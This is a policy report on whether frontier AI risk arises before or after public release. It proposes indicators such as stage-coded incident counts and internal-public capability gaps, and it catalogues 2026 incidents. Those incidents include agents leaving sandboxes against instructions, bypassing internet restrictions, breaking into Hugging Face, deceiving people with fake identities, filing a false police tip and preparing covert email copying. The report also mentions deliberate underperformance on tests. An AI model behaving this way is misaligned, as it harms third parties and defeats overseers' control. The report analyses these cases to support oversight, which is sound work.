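# Indicators of whether AI risk arises before or after public release

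## The release gate and the risks on each side of it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a new model reaches the public, its developer tests what it can do, adds safeguards against misuse and decides whether to release it. The release gate is this decision, together with the tests and safeguards.

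A release gate protects people well if serious harm can only start once customers have the model, but less well if harm can come from a model still inside the company or from changes the company makes after launch. Several measurements can partly show how far either happens: the number of incidents at each stage, the capability gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, the time a model waits before release, the share of computing power used for internal work, the frequency of updates, and the capabilities people discover in a model after launch. Interpreting any of these requires some knowledge of what happens to a model, in what order, and who can use it at each point.

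### A model's life, from training to update

| Stage | What happens | Who can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code | Research staff |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned rewards | Research staff |
| Internal deployment | Employees and in-house AI systems use the model for real work | The company |
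| Limited release | The company gives access to organisations it has selected | The company and those organisations |
| Public release | The company opens access to any paying or registered customer | Anyone with an account |
| Updates | The company changes the model, its safeguards or its tools | Anyone with an account |

During and after training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. Somebody could run, test or steal any of these copies.

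OpenAI has published enough about GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, to trace it through most of these stages. The training run was the company's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was also the first in which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. Older models were therefore doing consequential work inside the company before Astra was released.

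During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. These larger runs were for future versions of Astra, although the first version had not yet been released. The rows of the table therefore overlap in practice, and "the model" is a family of checkpoints at different stages.

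Before employees could use Astra, it had to pass a test of whether it stays within its instructions, which OpenAI's safety overview for the model calls a blocking alignment evaluation. OpenAI also encrypted the checkpoints. OpenAI's later and more general *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In research, models work in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and frontier training has no live internet access. Restrictions are considerably looser in internal deployment, where employees can let a model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's account.

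In its release tests, OpenAI measured Astra's skill at turning known software flaws into working attacks, and the model got a perfect score on a public benchmark. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests of its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested how the models behaved when given very hard hacking tasks with security infrastructure left nearby as a temptation. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards targeted that infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. These are all OpenAI's own figures, but they give a fair picture of how a developer examines capability, safeguards and the model's own behaviour.

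More ordinary tests cover harmful instructions, abusive content and misinformation, and often involve specialists who try to trick the model past its safeguards. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that companies have traditionally run such tests shortly before launch and are now spreading them through development.

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, and only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI intended the configuration that passed the release gate to be temporary. It expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to recalibrate them and widen access later.

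### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, is an early and brief argument against relying on the release gate. METR evaluates frontier models, and it included its own past work among the efforts that focus on testing before public deployment. It reasons that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys make sense as a last check before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. The same approach would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption, but a company can endanger people who never bought anything merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were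 not passengers.

In the simplest case, someone steals a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. METR points out that this risk is hard to undo. Withdrawing a public model ends misuse by customers, and halting internal use ends misuse by staff, but the weights can still be stolen. Theft does not make the months before release especially dangerous, though. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, judge that an outsider would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

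Unlike customers, insiders may have access to "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with every request and which developers keep for research and testing. Anthropic, for instance, ran a virology trial with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. An employee with bad intentions and access to such a version would face fewer obstacles than any customer. METR observes that a test run after that employee has started work does not address this risk.

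METR's remaining worry is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. An agent pursuing goals its developers never intended could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, including during training. This was mostly conjecture in January 2025. It became much less conjectural after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the agents involved were versions not available to ordinary users.

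A company's exposure depends on what it lets its models do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe how a company might let them read code and safety systems, write new code, and run it without a human check. They expect safeguards to be weaker for models used inside a company, because its reputation and sales depend on how its public models behave. They also say that much of this is speculation, because public evidence is lacking.

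Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The word "exclusively" makes measurement harder, because a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day the public gets it, even if employees keep running it with the safeguards off. Delaney and colleagues count such cases as internal use. That wider reading is more useful here, so in this report internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it.

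METR's list mostly leaves implicit the unseen acceleration of AI research, which later writers treat as one of the main dangers. If internal models speed up the building of their successors, a company has a reason to keep its best models to itself, since selling them would help its competitors. Delaney and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between internal and public capability. Some models might then never reach the release gate, a possibility that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also allows for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its models today determines which models the public gets later and how soon.

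METR recommends that developers forecast capabilities before training, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, monitor internal use and disclose how they make these decisions. Much of this amounts to running the same tests earlier. A developer that tests before its staff get the model, as OpenAI says it did with Astra, has answered much of the objection about insiders and agents, but the objection about theft remains because testing at any date does little to prevent it.

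### Harm after release, and the case for the gate

In a footnote, METR calls testing before release probably necessary and names the harms it can prevent: criminals using a model for hacking, and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Release extends access from a company's staff to anyone with an account. If the danger comes from a small fraction of users with bad intentions, it grows with the number of users, so it makes sense to test a model just before release.

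Public release also has the practical advantage of a date that everybody can see. A regulator can require a document by that date, and a journalist can notice its absence. Earlier gates are much harder to define. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes barring a company from using any checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after it files the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule needs a definition of which model families it covers, a threshold below which harmless models are exempt, an emergency exception and an auditor. It also needs a starting point, for which the post offers three candidates: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the company deploys.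 Legislators who want to regulate internal use face the same problem of definition.

Release also brings in outsiders, who find problems that the developer missed. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to watch for misuse, and had sold access to GPT-3 from its own servers in 2020 partly so that it could restrict access later. It later discovered and disrupted state-backed hackers who were abusing a newer model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. This supports release as a source of scrutiny and suggests that a model's risks are not all known when it is released.

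Several problems can arise after launch that no launch-day test covers. Users may find new ways around the safeguards, or the company may relax them. Customers may connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. The company may also replace the tested version with another under much the same name. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

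Developers have partly adopted METR's position. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a "Critical" one also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in the Critical class. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers severe harm from development, storage and use as well as from deployment. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Hardly anyone in this debate now claims that there is no risk before release. The open questions are how large that risk is compared with the risk after release, and whether their relative size is changing.

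### Signposts for a doubtful assumption

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for military planning under this kind of uncertainty, developed at the research organisation RAND for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions under an existing plan instead of predicting the future. They then pick out the assumptions whose failure would force a significant change of plan and that could plausibly fail within the period that matters. Dewar's later book of the same title calls these assumptions load-bearing and vulnerable.

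For each assumption, the planners then choose signposts, which Dewar and colleagues define as observable events, or measurements that cross a set level, that clearly show the assumption has become more or less likely to fail. One of their examples is the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices might fall if the Soviet Union opened up and sold more gas to Europe, so Shell's planners worked out in advance which politicians and economists, including Mikhail Gorbachev, might lead such an opening. Gorbachev's rise was a signpost, visible before any change in the price of gas.

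Planners also prepare shaping actions, which are meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which are meant for the case where it fails. OpenAI's 2026 measures fit this scheme fairly well, although the company does not use these terms. Cutting training systems off from the internet is a shaping action because it is meant to stop harm from escaping before release. IT之家 also describes a control that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds, which is a hedging action in case isolation fails.

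The timing of tests, safeguards and public disclosure depends on the assumption that serious risk begins at release. This assumption fails if risk arises earlier, inside the company, or grows later, through changes that the original tests did not cover. Dewar and colleagues' requirements for a good signpost, adapted to this case, give four criteria for judging any proposed indicator.

1. Does it track the location of risk? Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and admit that this is the hardest demand to meet. Their example is an assumption that the United States acts as the world's policeman. One United Nations peacekeeping mission would not refute it, and even several would only add up to corroboration. In the same way, a long wait before release could mean months of risky internal use or months of careful testing.
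2. Can it be observed? Planners should name who will monitor each signpost and make sure that the monitoring is feasible. For AI the useful question is whether anyone outside the company can see the quantity, or only read the company's account of it.
3. Does it move early enough? Dewar and colleagues compare the warning a signpost gives with the time a response takes. If the response takes longer than the warning allows, and nobody could carry it out quickly after the failure, planners should consider acting now. An indicator that moves only after an accident is of little use to a regulator who needs a year to write a rule.
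4. Is it hard to game? A military opponent may send false signals. An AI company can choose what to call a release, or which checkpoint starts the clock. The model is a possible source of false signals too, since some indicators rest on test results and a model may deliberately underperform in tests.

An indicator can fail one of these tests and still be worth watching. Failing the location test is the most serious, because the indicator may then be measuring something else.

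### Where risk arises and how much there is

If an indicator changes without a shift in when risk arises, the most likely cause is a change in the total amount of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models cause 10 serious incidents before release and 30 after it in one year. The next year the models are more capable and more widely used, and the figures are 20 and 60. Incidents before release have doubled, but they are still a quarter of the total. If the second year's figures were instead 10 and 10, because safeguards for customers had improved, the share before release would have risen to half, even though the company's internal work was no more dangerous than before.

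If risk grows in the same places, that is a reason to strengthen tests and safeguards at every stage, including the existing gate, whereas a shift towards the period before release is a reason to move some of the effort earlier, even in a year when total risk falls. The two changes will often happen together. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model such as Astra as a danger both in internal development and after deployment, so a more capable model can raise the risk on both sides of the gate. An indicator that covers only one side cannot show whether risk has grown or moved without a comparable figure from the other side, and that figure is often missing for internal use.

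## Counting incidents by the stage at which they happened

Incidents are the most direct evidence of where risk arises, because each one happened at some stage of a model's life. The other indicators measure conditions that might lead to harm, such as a wide gap between internal and public models, and a record of incidents can be used to test them. If that gap grew for years and nothing went wrong inside the companies, the size of the gap would probably be a poor guide to risk.

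The check needs a consistent way of counting, which doesn't exist yet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The security company Manifold found 59 cases of agents causing unintended harm between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Cyera, another security company, analysed 7,200 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 that involved damage by agents with no attacker, according to mrdecentralize's newsletter on agent security (2026). These totals are based on very different definitions, and none of them measures how many incidents happened before release.

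### A coding rule

To sort incidents by stage, a counter needs five facts about each case:

1. **Model:** the exact version, whether the public could use it on that date, and whether it ran with the safeguards that customers' versions have.
2. **Stage:** what somebody was using the model for. The options are training, a test by the developer, other work inside the developer, a test by an outside organisation, and use by a customer.
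3. **Harm:** who suffered it, if anyone did.
4. **Date of the event:** the day of the first harmful or unauthorised act.
5. **Date of disclosure:** the day on which the public could first learn what happened and whose model did it.

The reporting lag is the time between the two dates. The stage depends on how someone was using the model, regardless of its release status. If a developer tests a public model internally with the safeguards off, the case counts as a developer test, because the release gate controls only what customers get. A case is "mixed" if the model's release status and its use fall on different sides of the gate, or if it involved models of different release status.

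The table below applies the rule to cases that became public between November 2025 and November 2026. Each row is an episode, or a group of episodes that a company or news outlet described together.

| Case | Model | Stage | Who was harmed | Happened | Became known | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Claude, public | Customer use | Targets of the spying | Mid-September 2025 or earlier | 13 November 2025 | About 2 months or more |
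| Alibaba's ROME agents | ROME, in development | Inside, exact use unclear | No outside victim named | Not stated | December 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's collected misuse cases | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, public | Customer use | Governments, companies, individuals | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Meta's data exposure | Unnamed agent | Internal work | Meta and its users | March 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
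| Anthropic's hacking tests | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model | Developer's test, mixed | Three organisations | April to July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| OpenAI's GitHub posting | Unreleased model | Developer's test | Nobody seriously | 11 May 2026 or earlier | 20 July 2026 | At least 70 days |
| OpenAI's May training runs | Models in training | Training | Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | From 8 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 110 days |
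| Google's test | A Gemini model | Developer's test | Three companies | May 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI research agent | Inside, exact use unclear | Australian government | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's software store | Internal-only research model and others | Developer's test | OpenAI | From 26 June 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 61 days |
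| Hugging Face breach | Internal-only research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's test, mixed | Hugging Face and others | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 10 days |
| False police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5, public | Internal work, mixed | Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 83 days |
| UK government test | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Outside test, mixed | People the agents deceived | Found in August 2026 | Not stated | Unknown |
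| German wiki | OpenAI agents | Inside, exact use unclear | A wiki forum | Not stated | By 5 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's fourth test case | Early Opus 4.6 | Developer's test | A third party and a user | Not stated | By September 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI's September training run | Model in training | Training | Nobody named | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 5 days at most |
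| Epoch AI's website | Gemini 4 Argon, according to the tester | Outside test | Epoch AI | 20 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 27 days |
| Email-copying scripts | OpenAI agent | Not stated | Nobody | A few weeks earlier | 18 November 2026 | A few weeks |

### What happened in these cases

Both rows on customer use come from Anthropic, whose public models are called Claude. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out largely autonomous attacks. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By the time Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), many other groups were working the same way. One of them, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and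 took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

Several OpenAI rows belong to one chain of events, which the company traced in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents in training were given tasks they could not finish without files from the internet. Some of them turned an internal software store into a message board and found ways to get online. By 26 May, agents had used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. In late June, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity brought the store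 down on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. From 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and took private code and data in search of answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

The GitHub case involved a model that OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and had given to some employees. During an internal test, the model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's rules asked for a posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model got out of its sandbox and posted there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company quickly closed the posting, but other participants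 had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. The case belongs in the table because the model left its sandbox against instructions, even though the harm was trivial.

In Anthropic's test cases, the company and its contractor Irregular wrongly believed that certain test environments had no internet connection, and the models' prompts included this claim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the cases. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when evidence emerged that the target was real. Hindustan Times adds a fourth case, in which an early Opus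 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. It also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which Anthropic's July account does not mention, so a severity count based on first disclosures may be too low.

There is less evidence for some other rows. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the Google case, in which a Gemini model reached the internet from a badly configured sandbox and entered three companies' systems, and dates the Medicare case to June. OpenAI apologised for the Australian incident in September, and CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent exploiting a government website. Claw Times, crediting The Information and The Guardian, reports that an agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours to employees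 who weren't authorised to see it. The ROME agents attempted to mine cryptocurrency and took other unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's September training run, an agent got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Two rows concern tests by outsiders. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Anthropic and OpenAI models with lowered safeguards, and Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic's model used fake identities to deceive real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In October the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task, finding official answers to non-existent problems in a mathematics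 benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account, notes that Epoch could not confirm which model the agents used.

In the latest case, a near miss, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) mentions two more Anthropic cases, one in which an agent submitted a federal form against instructions and another in which an agent exploited a state website to get data without paying. They are not in the table because the article gives neither the model nor the date.

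### Mixed cases

OpenAI initially attributed the Hugging Face breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (quoted by Transformer in July). In its August report, the company described the more capable model as a research prototype that it never meant to release and that only a few employees used. Such a prototype would never have reached OpenAI's release tests, however early they were scheduled, whereas a pre-release model eventually would have.

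The prototype did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset. A count by release status would have to include the breach both before and after release, or divide it arbitrarily between the two. The rule above counts it once, as a test by the developer, because both models were running in OpenAI's own evaluations without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

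OpenAI and Anthropic both say their production safeguards would have caught or blocked this behaviour, though each company is judging its own products. If they are right, the same model can be more dangerous inside the company than outside it, which would be a strong reason to record safeguards as well as model names.

The false police tip is harder to classify. Haiku 4.5 is a small public model, and Anthropic was using it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On one of these, a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form with an invented sighting. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. Any customer could have set up the same process and got the same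 result. The case counts as internal work because Anthropic ran it, but it is weak evidence that unreleased models are especially dangerous.

Six of the incidents in the table happened during the developer's own tests, most of which tested hacking skill. One could object that these incidents are a side effect of the release gate and not an argument against it, since companies run such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before launch. I think this objection has some merit.

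Moving the same tests earlier without better isolation would probably cause more incidents of this kind. But the intrusion at Hugging Face was real regardless of the test's purpose, and it did not involve any customer's access to a model.

The table lists each incident by the stage at which harm surfaced, which may differ from the stage at which the problem began. OpenAI had trained the prototype while agents could use the improvised message board and reach the internet. When the company closed off that board, agents running the prototype built a new one. The behaviour may therefore have started in training, although the table lists the breach under testing.

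### Reporting lag

Manifold's 59 cases had a median lag of 70 days between the first act and disclosure, and most of the lags in the table are around or above that. Even in a well-documented case, the lag can depend on which dates are used. For the Hugging Face breach, it is 10 days from the first break-in, or 13 days from 8 July, when the agents reached the internet. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was, and OpenAI named itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The lag from the break-in to Hugging Face's announcement is only five days, but nobody could have assigned the case to a stage at that point.

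An incident can become public late because the company was slow to detect it or slow to disclose it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip and another 11 to make it public. It needed about three months to find the earliest of its test incidents, and then published within a week. At OpenAI, the delay was sometimes in disclosure. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and on 5 July responders found the takeover of the software store, but the public learned of both only on 26 August. Better monitoring would shorten delays in detection, while delays in disclosure depend on the company's willingness to publish or on a legal duty to report.

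The lag between an incident and its disclosure can badly distort a count by quarter. Eight of the cases inside developers have dates precise enough to assign both the event and its disclosure to a quarter, assuming the GitHub posting happened close to its latest possible date.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases by first act | Cases by disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 5 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth, to late November | 0 | 1 |

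None of these cases had been disclosed by the end of June, although five had already begun. Incidents then rise from zero to seven when counted by disclosure date, but fall from five to three when counted by event date. Neither trend is reliable. The rise partly reflects clustered disclosures, as OpenAI went public on 21 July and this prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. The fall at least partly reflects delayed disclosure, because some incidents from the later months are probably still secret.

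If Manifold's median delay of 70 days holds, about half of the incidents that began in mid-September were still undisclosed in late November. The true median is probably longer, because a list of disclosed incidents leaves out those that companies have yet to disclose. A fair comparison between quarters would allow each quarter's incidents the same time to be disclosed, for example by counting only those disclosed within 120 days of the first act. The count for a quarter would then not be complete until four months after the quarter ended.

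Public databases can add a further delay. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers events that ran from April to July. A chart based on entry dates would show the earliest of these events four or five months late.

### Which incidents come to light

Of the 13 cases inside developers, ten reached something outside the company, such as a website, a stranger's credentials or another firm's servers. The exceptions are the ROME agents, Meta's data exposure and the takeover of OpenAI's software store. The takeover became public as part of the account of the Hugging Face breach. Probably most internal failures don't reach outsiders, and those failures rarely become known. An agent that falsified research results, for example, would leave no outside victim to complain.

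Even an outside victim may not notice an incident. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. The Philadelphia police had caught the false tip as spam and learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them. The count therefore depends heavily on companies' willingness to search their own records and publish what they find. OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki incident, which became public through Reuters (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*). The count can also make a company that reports what it finds, as Anthropic did after reviewing 141,006 test runs, look worse than one that never searched or kept its findings secret.

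Misuse after release is under-detected for other reasons. Criminals and spies hide what they do, and the developer sees only their exchanges with the model, which may look harmless in isolation. Some also use other people's accounts. One attacker in Anthropic's September report worked for about three weeks through a key stolen from a victim. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which may mean the safeguards worked or the misuse escaped notice. The company says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they don't represent ordinary misuse. No row in the table involves harm from an update to a public model, like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Incident lists built around agents and hackers could easily miss that kind of harm.

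The choice of what to count as one case can reverse the result. If each row counts as one case, 13 of 18 cases (72%) happened inside a developer. But a single row covers all the misuse in Anthropic's September report. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 labelled groups for that report and omits at least one, the group linked to Russian espionage. If each of these 38 groups and each of Anthropic's three July test incidents counts as a separate case, 15 of 57 cases (26%) happened inside a developer. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of risk that arises before release, but the cases do show that serious incidents happen both before and after it.

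A count also doesn't reflect severity. The false tip and the Hugging Face breach each take up one row, though a spam filter caught the tip and the breach gave agents administrator-level access to another company's systems. The largest documented thefts in the table are on the customer side, where single operations took data from hundreds or thousands of organisations. A severity scale would help, but most disclosures contain too little detail to apply one. Only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's list came with the exact model and version, so even the first field of the coding rule would usually be incomplete.

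Finally, incident counts need to be compared with the amount of use. If a company doubles the number of agents it runs internally and its incidents double, each agent is as safe as before. Anthropic's July review is a rare source of data for calculating a rate. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and there is no equivalent for customers' use or everyday work inside the company. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. In his follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

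## The capability gap between internal and public models

The gap between a company's internal and public models might give earlier warning than incident counts, which include only harm that has already happened and often record it months late. If a company's best internal model is well ahead of anything its customers can use, new abilities, including dangerous ones, exist for a while only inside the company, where controls on public release don't address them.

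*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a gap between OpenAI's internal and public models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, but it also had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious international maths competition and would stay inside the company for months. Delaney and Acharya expected such gaps to widen as companies kept their best research tools from competitors.

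They also argue that a wide gap makes theft more worthwhile. A foreign government that steals the weights of a public model only reaches the point where the leading companies were some months earlier, so it needs the internal models to catch up. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues think internal models are probably no easier to steal, which is compatible with this argument because a theft can be more valuable without being easier. A gap can also be useful for defense. Delaney and Acharya suggest treating it as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get anything comparable. A wide gap is therefore fairly good evidence of where new capabilities are, but weaker evidence of where harm will come from.

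### Points and months

A company's capability gap on a given date is the score of its best internal model on some test minus the score of its best public model on the same test. A model on limited release does not count as public, so Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, would have widened Anthropic's gap for as long as it was the company's strongest model.

A gap measured in points means little to anyone who doesn't know the test, but dividing it by the rate of progress converts it to time. Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later Epoch update, with data to 1 September 2026, gave 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, a company whose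 best internal model is 5 points ahead of its best public one has a gap of four months.

Unreleased models normally have no ECI score, so outsiders can rarely do this subtraction. They can estimate the result from two quantities that are easier to find. Suppose a company releases every model a fixed time after finishing it. Today's best public model is then the one that was the best internal model when that period began, and the gap is whatever progress the company has made since:

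**gap ≈ rate of progress × release delay**

If models improve by 15 ECI points a year and a company releases them after two months, its internal models are 2.5 points ahead of its public ones. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the delay stays the same, the gap doubles to 5 points. The gap can therefore grow without the company becoming more secretive or cautious, or testing its models for longer before release.

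If progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, a two-month delay between internal and public models produces a gap of 5 points instead of 2.5. The gap in months stays the same, so it can't show the effect of faster progress, and anyone watching for that effect also needs the gap in points. Converting points to months can mislead outsiders, who usually know only the rate at which public models improve. If they divided the 5-point gap by an outdated public rate of 15 points a year, they would get four months, twice the true delay.

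The formula gives an average, but the gap on a given day can be far from that average because models improve in jumps. If a company finishes a new model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and releases it two months later, its gap is 7.5 points for two months and then zero for four, which averages 2.5. A single measurement would find a gap of either 7.5 points or zero. Two measurements about a year apart could show a large rise or fall even if the company's behaviour had not changed. Identifying a trend therefore requires several measurements a year, or at least two taken at the same point in the release cycle.

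The formula also assumes that every model is eventually released to the public. The research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it had no release delay to enter. Such a gap closes only when the company releases a later model that is at least as good.

### The same model with fewer restrictions

Internal and public models can also differ in their safeguards, which is easy to confuse with a difference in capability. OpenAI says the public version of GPT-5.6 combines protections trained into the model, real-time checks, monitoring, and levels of access that depend on trust and risk. An employee who runs the same model without those safeguards can get help that a customer can't, even though the model is no more capable.

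A careless tester could mistake a difference in safeguards for a capability gap. If the public version refuses most questions on a hacking benchmark and the internal version answers them, the internal version will score much higher even if the two have identical weights. A fair comparison requires turning off the safeguards on both versions or using tasks that neither refuses.

The Hugging Face breach involved both kinds of gap. One model was a prototype more capable than anything on sale, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without its production safeguards. A company could close the safeguard gap in a day by applying its customer safeguards to its own staff and agents. This would hinder research somewhat and would not narrow the capability gap.

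### Tests that have run out of room

As public models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, the measured gap between them and internal models shrinks towards zero, even if the real gap does not. Even a company that wanted to publish its capability gap would therefore struggle to find a test for it. When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). An internal model can beat Astra by at most 2.4 percentage points on this test, however much better it is at mathematics.

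A combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more useful than a single benchmark because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. The measured gap between the best internal and public models then depends on the few benchmarks that still separate them. Results also vary with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts, so both models need to be tested with the same one.

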